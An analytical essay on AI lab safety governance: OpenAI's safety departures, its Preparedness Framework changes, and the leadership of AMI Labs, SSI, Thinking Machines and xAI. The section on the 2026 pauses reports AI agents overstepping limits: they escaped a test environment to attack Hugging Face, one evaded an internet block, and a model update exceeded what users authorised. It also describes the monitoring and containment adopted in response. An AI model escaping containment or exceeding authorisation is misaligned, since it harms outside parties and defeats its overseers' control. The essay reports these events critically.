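OpenAI closed the team within days and moved its members to other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research, and Leike went to Anthropic. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Eleven days after Leike's criticism, the board created its Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Leike's resignation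 may have done more for oversight than his complaints inside the company had, although OpenAI didn't present the committee as a response to him.

### Further departures in 2024

Five more people who ran or supervised safety work changed jobs in the following six months.

| Person and date | Job | Stated reason | OpenAI's response | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, July | Head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks | None; OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning | Altman said he was working on an important research project | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over the team |
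| John Schulman, August | Head of alignment research | To concentrate on alignment at Anthropic; he denied that OpenAI lacked support for it | Altman thanked him | Alignment research stayed within the research division |
| Mira Murati, September | Chief technology officer | Time and space to explore on her own | Altman called this and two other exits that day amicable | Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki led research without her |
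| Miles Brundage, October | Head of AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were | More independence and freedom to publish | The company said it supported his decision | OpenAI closed the team and spread its staff among others |
| Lilian Weng, November | Head of safety systems | To try something new after almost seven years | The company thanked her | Johannes Heidecke took over |

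These reasons don't amount to a walkout over safety. Schulman made a point of denying it, when the restrictions on criticism no longer applied. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, but added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. People about to look for partners or investors have reason to be tactful, so the denials are not conclusive.

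OpenAI's handling of the vacant posts is firmer evidence. It replaced Weng and gave the Preparedness team new managers. Most of Brundage's staff kept their jobs, but OpenAI no longer had the team that advised management on whether the company itself was ready.

### Safety merges into research in 2026

On 25 September 2024, the day Murati announced her exit, Altman said that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees and that its purpose was to promote the company's mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes it as Superalignment's successor, which overstates its role, because explaining a mission to colleagues is useful but does not replace research on controlling advanced AI.

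By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded this team too, after 16 months. It moved the seven employees elsewhere, called the change a routine reorganisation and made Achiam its "chief futurist". In July, at least five months after the team closed, Achiam announced that he was leaving OpenAI, where he had worked for almost nine years. He said he had been considering it for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a leading developer, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026).

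Heidecke's exit became public on 10 July 2026. Mark Chen, by then the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The Next Web gives no reason for Heidecke's departure. Its article reports both that he left after the reorganisation and that the reorganisation followed his exit, so it doesn't show which prompted the other.

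Chen's explanation was that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. His memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), also mentioned faster training and shorter release cycles. That pace makes work harder for a separate safety team. If the team sees a model only shortly before launch, the developers have already made many of the decisions that shaped it, and fixing a problem becomes slow and expensive.

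Critics answer that a team reporting to the head of research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Researchers who sit together are more likely to notice a problem early, but independence matters once people disagree about whether the problem should stop a launch. Under the 2026 arrangement, Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she can order research teams to stop without asking another executive, but she can also settle a dispute before Altman or the board hears about it.

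OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year at the company, where she was reportedly the only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

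Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, so the dispute is largely about whether to call the result a team. Subject specialists may well understand their own risks better than generalists. But someone still has to combine their findings, since a model that is good at hacking and also acts for long periods without supervision is more dangerous than either ability suggests. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI had hired a Head of Preparedness earlier in the year. The spokesperson's August statement did not mention that person.

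### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's safety framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI told governments before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 that it was setting up a Preparedness team to lead this work. It published the first version of the framework that December and replaced it in April 2025, after the departures of 2024.

| | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) |
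|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy; a continuing search for unknown risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical, scored before and after safeguards | High and Critical |
| When OpenAI may release a model | Risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
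| When OpenAI must stop development | Risk after safeguards is critical | A model reaches Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival is less careful | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements, if it says so and stays more protective than the rival |
| Who does the work | The Preparedness team, with monthly reports to management and the board | No named team; separate reports for major releases |
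| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | "Deprioritized" |
| Final decision | Management; the board may reverse it | The chief executive or a person he designates; the board may reverse it |

OpenAI loosened most of the procedural promises in the table. More than a year before the *Financial Times* report, it also removed the Preparedness team from the list of those responsible for carrying out the framework. By the time of the August 2026 quarrel over the team, it no longer had a role under OpenAI's own rules.

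Critics objected to the substance of the changes as well as the procedure. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for dropping the search for unknown risks, since adding risks only after someone identifies them defeats the purpose of looking in advance. Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the new version was not much of a commitment and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

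The most visible deletion was persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that the Preparedness Framework now covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it met Californian and European requirements. Because of those requirements, OpenAI's published commitments again covered manipulation, a risk it had removed by choice, though in a document limited to specific legal duties. OpenAI also said in that document that it would keep using and revising the Preparedness Framework.

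One change in 2025 made the rules stricter. In the first version, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. One was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. OpenAI replaced this phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. The other way, carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal, stayed the same. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached Critical, its *Path to Astra* described the model in words close to the new test. Under the old wording, the company might have had more room to argue that Astra fell short.

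OpenAI missed its own stated expectation, set in 2025, that it would update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, but its designation of Astra two weeks later still linked to the April 2025 announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). This wasn't strictly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation and not made a promise, but the company still had to decide how to handle its most dangerous model under rules it had already called out of date.

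### The pauses of August and September 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

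OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Forecasting what models would be able to do had been one of the Preparedness team's tasks under the 2023 framework. But neither reorganisation is likely to have caused the lapse, because the attack began the day after Heidecke's exit and the merger became public, and before the reported break-up of the Preparedness team.

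OpenAI then slowed its own work several times:

- After the attack it paused some work on advanced models that could run code or reach the internet.
- On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.
- On 18 August it announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.
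- On 20 September an agent in training got past the block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, the company denied that it was merely reacting to the attack and described a wider tightening of standards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

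The new monitoring is probably the clearest sign of the resources OpenAI was willing to commit. Classifiers analyze a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and OpenAI aims to be alerted within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that automated investigators then examine what the model did and how it reasoned. Constantin reported that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a run needs, and that OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

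The resemblance to the old 20% pledge is a coincidence, but the comparison is useful. Monitoring protects OpenAI from accidents in its current training, and skipping it had just led to an attack on another company. The Superalignment team's research might have helped years later, with models that didn't yet exist. A company under commercial pressure will find spending on monitoring much easier to justify, whoever leads its safety teams.

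OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) from Radar Digital, a small outlet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported OpenAI's announcement of the restart on 23 October, so the public seems to have learned of it about three weeks late. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the September lapse to a configuration error. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out.

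OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had begun releasing in September. In internal tests, the update had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November OpenAI said it was holding the update back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so it could still release it later.

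This is stronger evidence that OpenAI's safety function works than the training pauses are, because the company gave up a planned product based on its own tests. It also had a commercial reason to delay, since customers would be unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Still, less than three months after the merger, someone inside the company had tested for the problem and management had acted on the result.

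#### Who decided, and under what pressure

The framework gives final decisions to the chief executive or a person he designates, so Altman was formally responsible for both the pauses and the delay. Pachocki and Glaese explained them publicly. Glaese said that teams could not resume their stopped work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This supports Chen's case for the merger, because Glaese both stated the safety requirements and managed the researchers who had to wait. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees such decisions, but OpenAI has presented these as management's own.

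OpenAI had several outside reasons to be careful. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating its advertising, user data and internal policies. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also object if OpenAI ignored the safety conditions of its 2025 reorganisation. Another attack on an outside company would have hurt the share sale and might have led to regulation. Meanwhile, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, and in September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI could therefore pause with a little less fear that its closest rival would get ahead.

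The pauses may have been sincere, but they are poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done without an attack, a listing and investigators. OpenAI's response to the smaller incident in September is more informative, because it stopped much more than the run in which the incident happened. But the company was already under close scrutiny by then.

### Outside evaluators and proposed limits

In September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators get some of the internal resources that researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the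 voluntary White House Accord that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, testing among other things whether training has encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This is considerably better than having no outsiders present, although Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

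Altman and Brockman went further on 1 December and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed an agreed threshold, and society would decide how high the limits should go. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI favours basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki conceded that its values are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

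The two founders cited the September pause as an example of a costly choice made without knowing whether rivals had similar standards. They propose that everyone accept the same rules so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause alone. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to safety incidents.

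### Whether the departures were cause or effect

The dates mostly suggest that OpenAI's priorities changed before its safety leaders left. Leike's team was short of computing power before he resigned, and OpenAI had closed Achiam's team before he announced his exit. Amodei's group left after the company turned towards profit, although he denies that this was the reason. These departures look like a response to decisions that Altman and his colleagues had already made.

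Departures may still have made it easier for OpenAI to close safety teams, since it closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness only after their leaders had left. Management may have been waiting for the chance, or the teams may have had nobody else senior enough to defend their budgets. Either explanation fits the claim that colleagues restrain a chief executive, at least over which teams he keeps. That claim fits the 20% pledge less well, because two of the company's most respected scientists were running Superalignment when it failed to get the promised computing power.

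The 2025 framework came after the departures of 2024, so it is the best candidate for a commitment that weakened because people left. Competition explains some of the weakening at least as well. OpenAI acknowledged borrowing from Anthropic's and Meta's policies, and Anthropic had already widened its own exception for cases where rivals are careless. Anthropic still had its founders, so departures can't explain its change.

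OpenAI was also losing senior people outside its safety teams. According to Expansión, the 2026 departures included the former head of product, the head of the video generator Sora, the marketing chief, the long-serving executive Brad Lightcap and the chief revenue officer. Some left for health reasons. With so much turnover before a share listing, several safety leaders would probably have left that year even without any complaint about safety.

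The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of the claim, that OpenAI depended on its earlier safety leaders to restrain Altman. The company took its most expensive precautions when nearly all of those leaders had left, but only after its agents had attacked another company. The earlier leaders might have insisted on monitoring before the test began, or they might have underestimated the model as their successors did.

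## Splitting or combining the research and operating jobs

OpenAI's safety leaders worked under a chief executive who also had to sell ChatGPT. In 2025 the company tried to separate those jobs by hiring a second chief executive for its products, so that Sam Altman could spend more time on research, computing power and safety. Start-ups led by well-known AI scientists and former OpenAI executives have faced the same choice and decided differently.

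The main argument for combining the jobs is that it keeps a company's attention on research. A research founder who is also chief executive can refuse to build a product that would take scientists away from the central problem, without persuading a head of sales. Anthropic, whose research founders run it, is the largest company of this kind. But when the person who sets the research direction also controls hiring and spending, few colleagues are in a position to say it is wrong.

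Splitting the jobs brings in a manager who knows how to sell software, build large departments and negotiate contracts, which most scientists have never done. It can also give the scientist more time for research, because the manager meets investors and settles disputes. The danger is that whoever brings in the money begins to decide what the researchers study.

### OpenAI's second chief executive

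In May 2025 OpenAI announced that Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had sat on OpenAI's board since March 2024, would become its chief executive of applications. She started that August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*, says she ran product and business and was effectively Altman's deputy. Altman remained chief executive of the whole company and Simo reported to him, so the division was less equal than her title implied. The arrangement was meant to give Altman more time for the work his research chiefs led, but it did not put a scientist in charge, since his own background is in business.

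Simo went on medical leave in April 2026. Over the next four months, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over most of what she and the other business executives had run. He was already in charge of building the company's computing infrastructure.

| Date | Who led products | What happened to product strategy |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to April 2026 | Simo | In early 2026 OpenAI began closing smaller projects to concentrate on ChatGPT and coding |
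| April 2026 | Brockman, as a stand-in | The concentration continued; the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, moved to special projects |
| May 2026 | Brockman, permanently | He merged ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the service for outside developers under one core team |
| July 2026 | Brockman | Simo became a part-time adviser, and OpenAI divided her duties among three people |
| August 2026 | Brockman | He also ran most of the commercial operation; Lightcap and the chief revenue officer left |

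The largest change came in May. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* reported that the new core team would build a "super app" combining ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser, and that the company wanted to simplify its product range before a possible share listing.

OpenAI began narrowing its products before Greg Brockman took control of them, so the dates don't suggest that a founder had replaced a hired executive's strategy with his own. It had already closed several "side quests", including its video generator Sora, because of competition from Anthropic in coding and from Google among consumers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team*. OpenAI also told *Wired*, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026), that Simo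 had worked with Brockman on the reorganisation and that it expected her back. In July she announced that a chronic illness had worsened and that her recovery would take longer than she had hoped. Her exit is therefore not evidence that dividing the jobs had failed.

Lightcap joined in 2018 and set up OpenAI's first finance, legal and sales teams. He was chief financial officer until 2022 and then chief operating officer until the April reshuffle. On 11 August he said he was leaving to "start something new" and that he believed in OpenAI more than ever (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*).

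Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left the same month after eight months in the job. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that Brockman called to tell her that her time at the company was ending. Parekh's newsletter issue *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, found that each departure had widened Brockman's authority and that he now answered only to Altman. Parekh reads the changes as a deliberate effort to give the company a single operator before a listing planned for 2027. That may be right, although illness caused the first vacancy and Lightcap seems to have chosen to leave.

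#### Whether sales directed the research

OpenAI seems to have let the market shape what it built in 2026. It gave up Sora to concentrate on products that could compete with Anthropic's, and the heads of Sora and of OpenAI for Science both left in April. This fits the worry that revenue will determine the research agenda once a commercial executive is in place. But Brockman, a co-founder and engineer, pursued customers as keenly as a hired executive would have. He told staff in a memo that the aim of his reorganisation was "to win across both consumer and enterprise".

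The case for bringing in commercial leaders looks weaker than it did in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% during part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, while Simo was on leave or already gone. Parekh attributes the rise to GPT-5.6, which cost customers much less than Anthropic's best model. Research and pricing may have mattered more than who ran sales, though the teams that Simo, Lightcap and Dresser had built probably made customers easier to win.

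Concentrating authority in Brockman has not stopped OpenAI from holding a product back, since it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra when he was running products, infrastructure and most of the business. Cybersecurity may be a harder test, because The Information reported that by November he was pushing the company further into that field, in which OpenAI rates its own leading model as Critical. He and Altman are also behind the proposal for shared limits on superhuman AI, which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Brockman has a large say both in how hard OpenAI sells its most dangerous capability and in what restraints it proposes. The only manager above him is Altman, whom he followed out of the company in 2023.

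### The research founder as chairman at AMI Labs

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, to develop "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 he chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive and became executive chairman himself.

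LeCun called himself "too disorganized" to be chief executive, according to The Decoder. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* presents the split as a deliberate way to free him for research. He also lives in New York, where he still teaches, while the company is headquartered in Paris.

LeCun's experience at Meta may explain why he wanted to be chairman and not just chief scientist. By his account, researchers there had many new ideas, but the product teams used only what was safe and proven. If so, Meta's researchers had freedom but little influence, which is a different problem from sales dictating research. A company that hires a commercial chief executive could easily end up with the same problem. As chairman, he has a say in strategy that he lacked at Meta, which had reorganised its AI work around another leader.

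LeBrun seems unlikely to hurry the scientists. He once worked in LeCun's research group at Meta, and he has said that AMI is not a start-up that can release a product in three months and have revenue in six, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, so it does not need customers soon.

LeBrun has one conflict of interest. He remains chairman and chief AI scientist of Nabla, which will be one of AMI's first partners and get early access to its research, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). Nabla needs models that work in clinics, and LeBrun might be tempted to favour research on them. The temptation is fairly small so far, because AMI has more money than its partners could offer it.

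AMI has promised to put research before commercial applications and to release code openly. LeBrun also says the company will concentrate on uses where reliability, controllability and safety matter. These promises concern how well the products work and are much narrower than OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments on catastrophic risk. LeCun would probably not want to go further. In Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed the attack on Hugging Face on leaky, badly designed test environments and called such incidents "totally preventable". Giving a research founder more control protects that founder's own priorities, and scientists disagree about which dangers are real.

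### Safe Superintelligence and the promise to sell nothing

Safe Superintelligence split the research and operating jobs from the start. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor and entrepreneur, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Sutskever became chief scientist and Gross became chief executive. The founders promised to work only on safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until it was ready to release as their first product, so that commercial pressure would not affect their work on safety.

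Gross left on 29 June 2025 to join Meta. A few days later Sutskever announced that he was now formally chief executive, that Levy was president and that the technical staff still reported to him. This changed little for the scientists, but it made Sutskever responsible for the investors as well.

He has since left himself room to change the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it was good to be free of day-to-day competition, but that the company might do something else because superintelligence might take a long time and because he saw value in letting the world use the most powerful AI. This loosened the original promise, which he had made himself as a founder. It came four months after he changed jobs, but a change in his view of how fast AI would progress explains it at least as well.

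The promise still held in July 2026. The company had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). That month it announced an investment from Nvidia and access to the chip maker's newest computing platform. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, citing The Information, put the investment at several billion dollars and reported that the start-up expected its computing power to grow tenfold within a year. Its last known valuation was $32 billion, in April 2025.

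The position became less clear in August, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, said the company would launch its first language model within days. Sutskever did not comment, so the claim comes only from an investor. If the company puts an ordinary language model on sale, it will have abandoned its original promise. A free research release would be easier to reconcile with that promise, especially given what Sutskever told Patel.

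Globes also reported speculation that the model changes its own weights as it reads new material, whereas today's models stay fixed after training. If so, tests before release would reveal less about how the model behaves a month later, and a company founded on safety would especially need outside checks. The only outsider known to have studied its research closely is Nvidia, which received "rare access" before investing, according to Exame. Nvidia presumably wanted to know whether the research was promising, and it will profit if the company buys more chips.

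### Murati's control of Thinking Machines

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, a few months after leaving OpenAI, and has been its chief executive throughout. She trained as a mechanical engineer and made her career in product management, so she is not a research founder in the sense that Sutskever is. John Schulman, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, is chief scientist. But press reports in 2025 said that Murati's vote on the board outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. If so, she can settle any argument about research or business, whatever titles others hold.

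Murati's public remarks are hard to reconcile with that arrangement. In Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026), she reflected on her time at OpenAI and said that decision-making "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be "checks and balances". She proposed sharing knowledge and tools so that more people could take part, which might limit one company's power over AI but does not limit her power over her own company.

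Several of Murati's co-founders have left Thinking Machines. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, returned to OpenAI with Luke Metz, and Sam Schoenholz went back early that year too, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup de inteligență artificială, fondat de o IT-istă născută în Albania*. Zoph took charge of OpenAI's sales to businesses and left again in June. Soumith Chintala, formerly of Meta, replaced him at Thinking Machines. Observer counted five founding members who had left for Meta by June 2026, after Murati reportedly refused Meta's offer to buy the company for $1 billion. By November a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко's article on the Russian site RB.RU, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

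A co-founder who disagrees with a chief executive holding a decisive vote can only persuade her or leave. But the co-founders who left may have done so for reasons other than disagreement, since Meta was paying researchers a great deal and those who didn't go there were returning to a much larger company. Their departures leave Murati with fewer colleagues who helped found the company.

Thinking Machines has kept its promise of openness despite these losses. Murati had said that the company would share its work, and in July 2026 it released Inkling, a model whose weights anyone can download, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*. The release also suited the business. The company's first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt open models, which at first came from Meta and Alibaba, according to The Daily Upside's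 *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. Having its own open model makes Thinking Machines less dependent on rivals. The promise will be better tested when keeping it would reduce the company's sales.

Money may limit Murati more than her board does. In March 2026 Thinking Machines agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, beginning in 2027. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50–60 billion. In September Thinking Machines was negotiating to raise $5–6 billion, about a tenth of that cost, with Nvidia providing roughly half (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the valuation at $40 billion or more before the new money. The company was still preparing the round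 in November.

### Investors' pressure and colleagues' objections

| Company | Who leads research | Who runs the business | Who could overrule the chief executive | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki | Brockman, under Altman | The board, which the nonprofit foundation appoints | Preparing to list its shares |
| AMI Labs | LeCun, with Saining Xie as chief science officer | LeBrun | The board, which LeCun chairs | Research stage, with $1.03 billion raised in March 2026 |
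| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever | Sutskever, with Levy as president | Not public | No product in July 2026; one investor expected a model in August |
| Thinking Machines | Schulman, under Murati | Murati | No other director, according to 2025 press reports | One open model and one tool on sale; raising about $5 billion in November 2026 |

Combining the jobs has not kept commercial pressure away from research. Safe Superintelligence has no sales department, but its investors have reportedly been pushing for a product. The company has no revenue, so Sutskever must persuade investors each time he needs many more computers, whereas OpenAI can also spend money from its customers. A little revenue might make a research founder freer to ignore investors, provided it comes from something the researchers wanted to build anyway.

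AMI Labs has a milder form of the same weakness, because its investors have agreed to wait and have not yet had to wait long. Nvidia has invested in all three start-ups. It may never interfere in their research, but if it did, they would find it hard to resist because Nvidia supplies both money and chips.

Founders don't have to answer to the operating executives they hire. Altman could redistribute Simo's duties, and Brockman could tell Dresser to leave after eight months. LeBrun is slightly more secure, because replacing him would require LeCun to find another chief executive or take on a job he says he would do badly. Scientists of the founder's own standing are better placed to object, but they are also the people rivals most want to hire, and Thinking Machines has lost several of them. At Safe Superintelligence, it falls mainly to Levy, the only co-founder who stayed with Sutskever,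 to object.

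## xAI after its co-founders left

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, and by the end of March 2026 all eleven had left. Musk stayed in charge throughout. The company, now part of SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok, which Musk put on his social media site, X.

Most of xAI's commitments weakened while the majority of its co-founders were still there, including the one in charge of safety. This is evidence against the idea that co-founders help hold a leader to a company's promises.

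### Eleven departures

Musk recruited xAI's first team from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The company's goal, according to Fortune (2023), was to build artificial general intelligence that could understand the universe. Kyle Kosic, who ran the computing infrastructure, was the first to leave, returning to OpenAI in April 2024, according to Observer (2026). Christian Szegedy, formerly of Google, left in February 2025, and Igor Babuschkin, the main developer of Grok, left that summer. Greg Yang followed in January 2026.

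In February 2026 Musk merged xAI with SpaceX in a deal that reportedly valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Days later Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, and Jimmy Ba, who led safety, announced that they were leaving. The five remaining co-founders had all left by the end of March. The Tech Portal (2026) reported that Ross Nordeen was the last to go, a few days after Manuel Kroiss. SpaceX went public in June, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October Musk renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence after President Trump called for people to use that term, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

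Several co-founders left with friendly messages, none of which gave safety as a reason. Szegedy said he was on good terms with the team and that xAI had "a bright future". Yang had Lyme disease and believed that pushing himself hard at xAI had weakened his immune system and brought out the symptoms. He kept advising the company informally. Wu thanked Musk and recalled "all those battles we have fought together" (The Decoder, *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup*, 2026). Ba wrote that he was proud of the team and would stay close to it as a friend. Kosic made no public statement.

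Babuschkin is the most ambiguous case. He left shortly after Grok had published antisemitic posts, and started what The Decoder calls an AI safety fund, though Observer describes it as a venture firm for AI research and start-ups. Junior staff were blunter, but their complaints were not about safety. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on audio models, complained of 12-hour days and said all the AI labs were building the same thing.

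The co-founders' polite farewells are limited evidence, as polite farewells were at OpenAI. SpaceX was preparing to list its shares, and anyone who held some had a financial reason not to criticise the company.

Musk gave two explanations for the departures. In February he wrote that a fast-growing company's structure has to evolve, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". That suggests he pushed some of them out. A few weeks later he said xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as he once had to do at Tesla. The second explanation may be partly true, but Musk had set up the original structure himself. It also doesn't account for everyone, since Yang was ill and Kosic had left almost two years earlier. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) lists other possible causes, including tension over the pace of product development and Musk's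 frustration that people used xAI's chatbot "companions" less than he expected.

### Responsibility for safety after Ba

Ba led safety until 10 February 2026, and xAI does not appear to have named a successor. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was still an adviser when Ba left, but an adviser cannot delay a release. In its current safety framework, xAI says it designates "risk owners" but does not name them.

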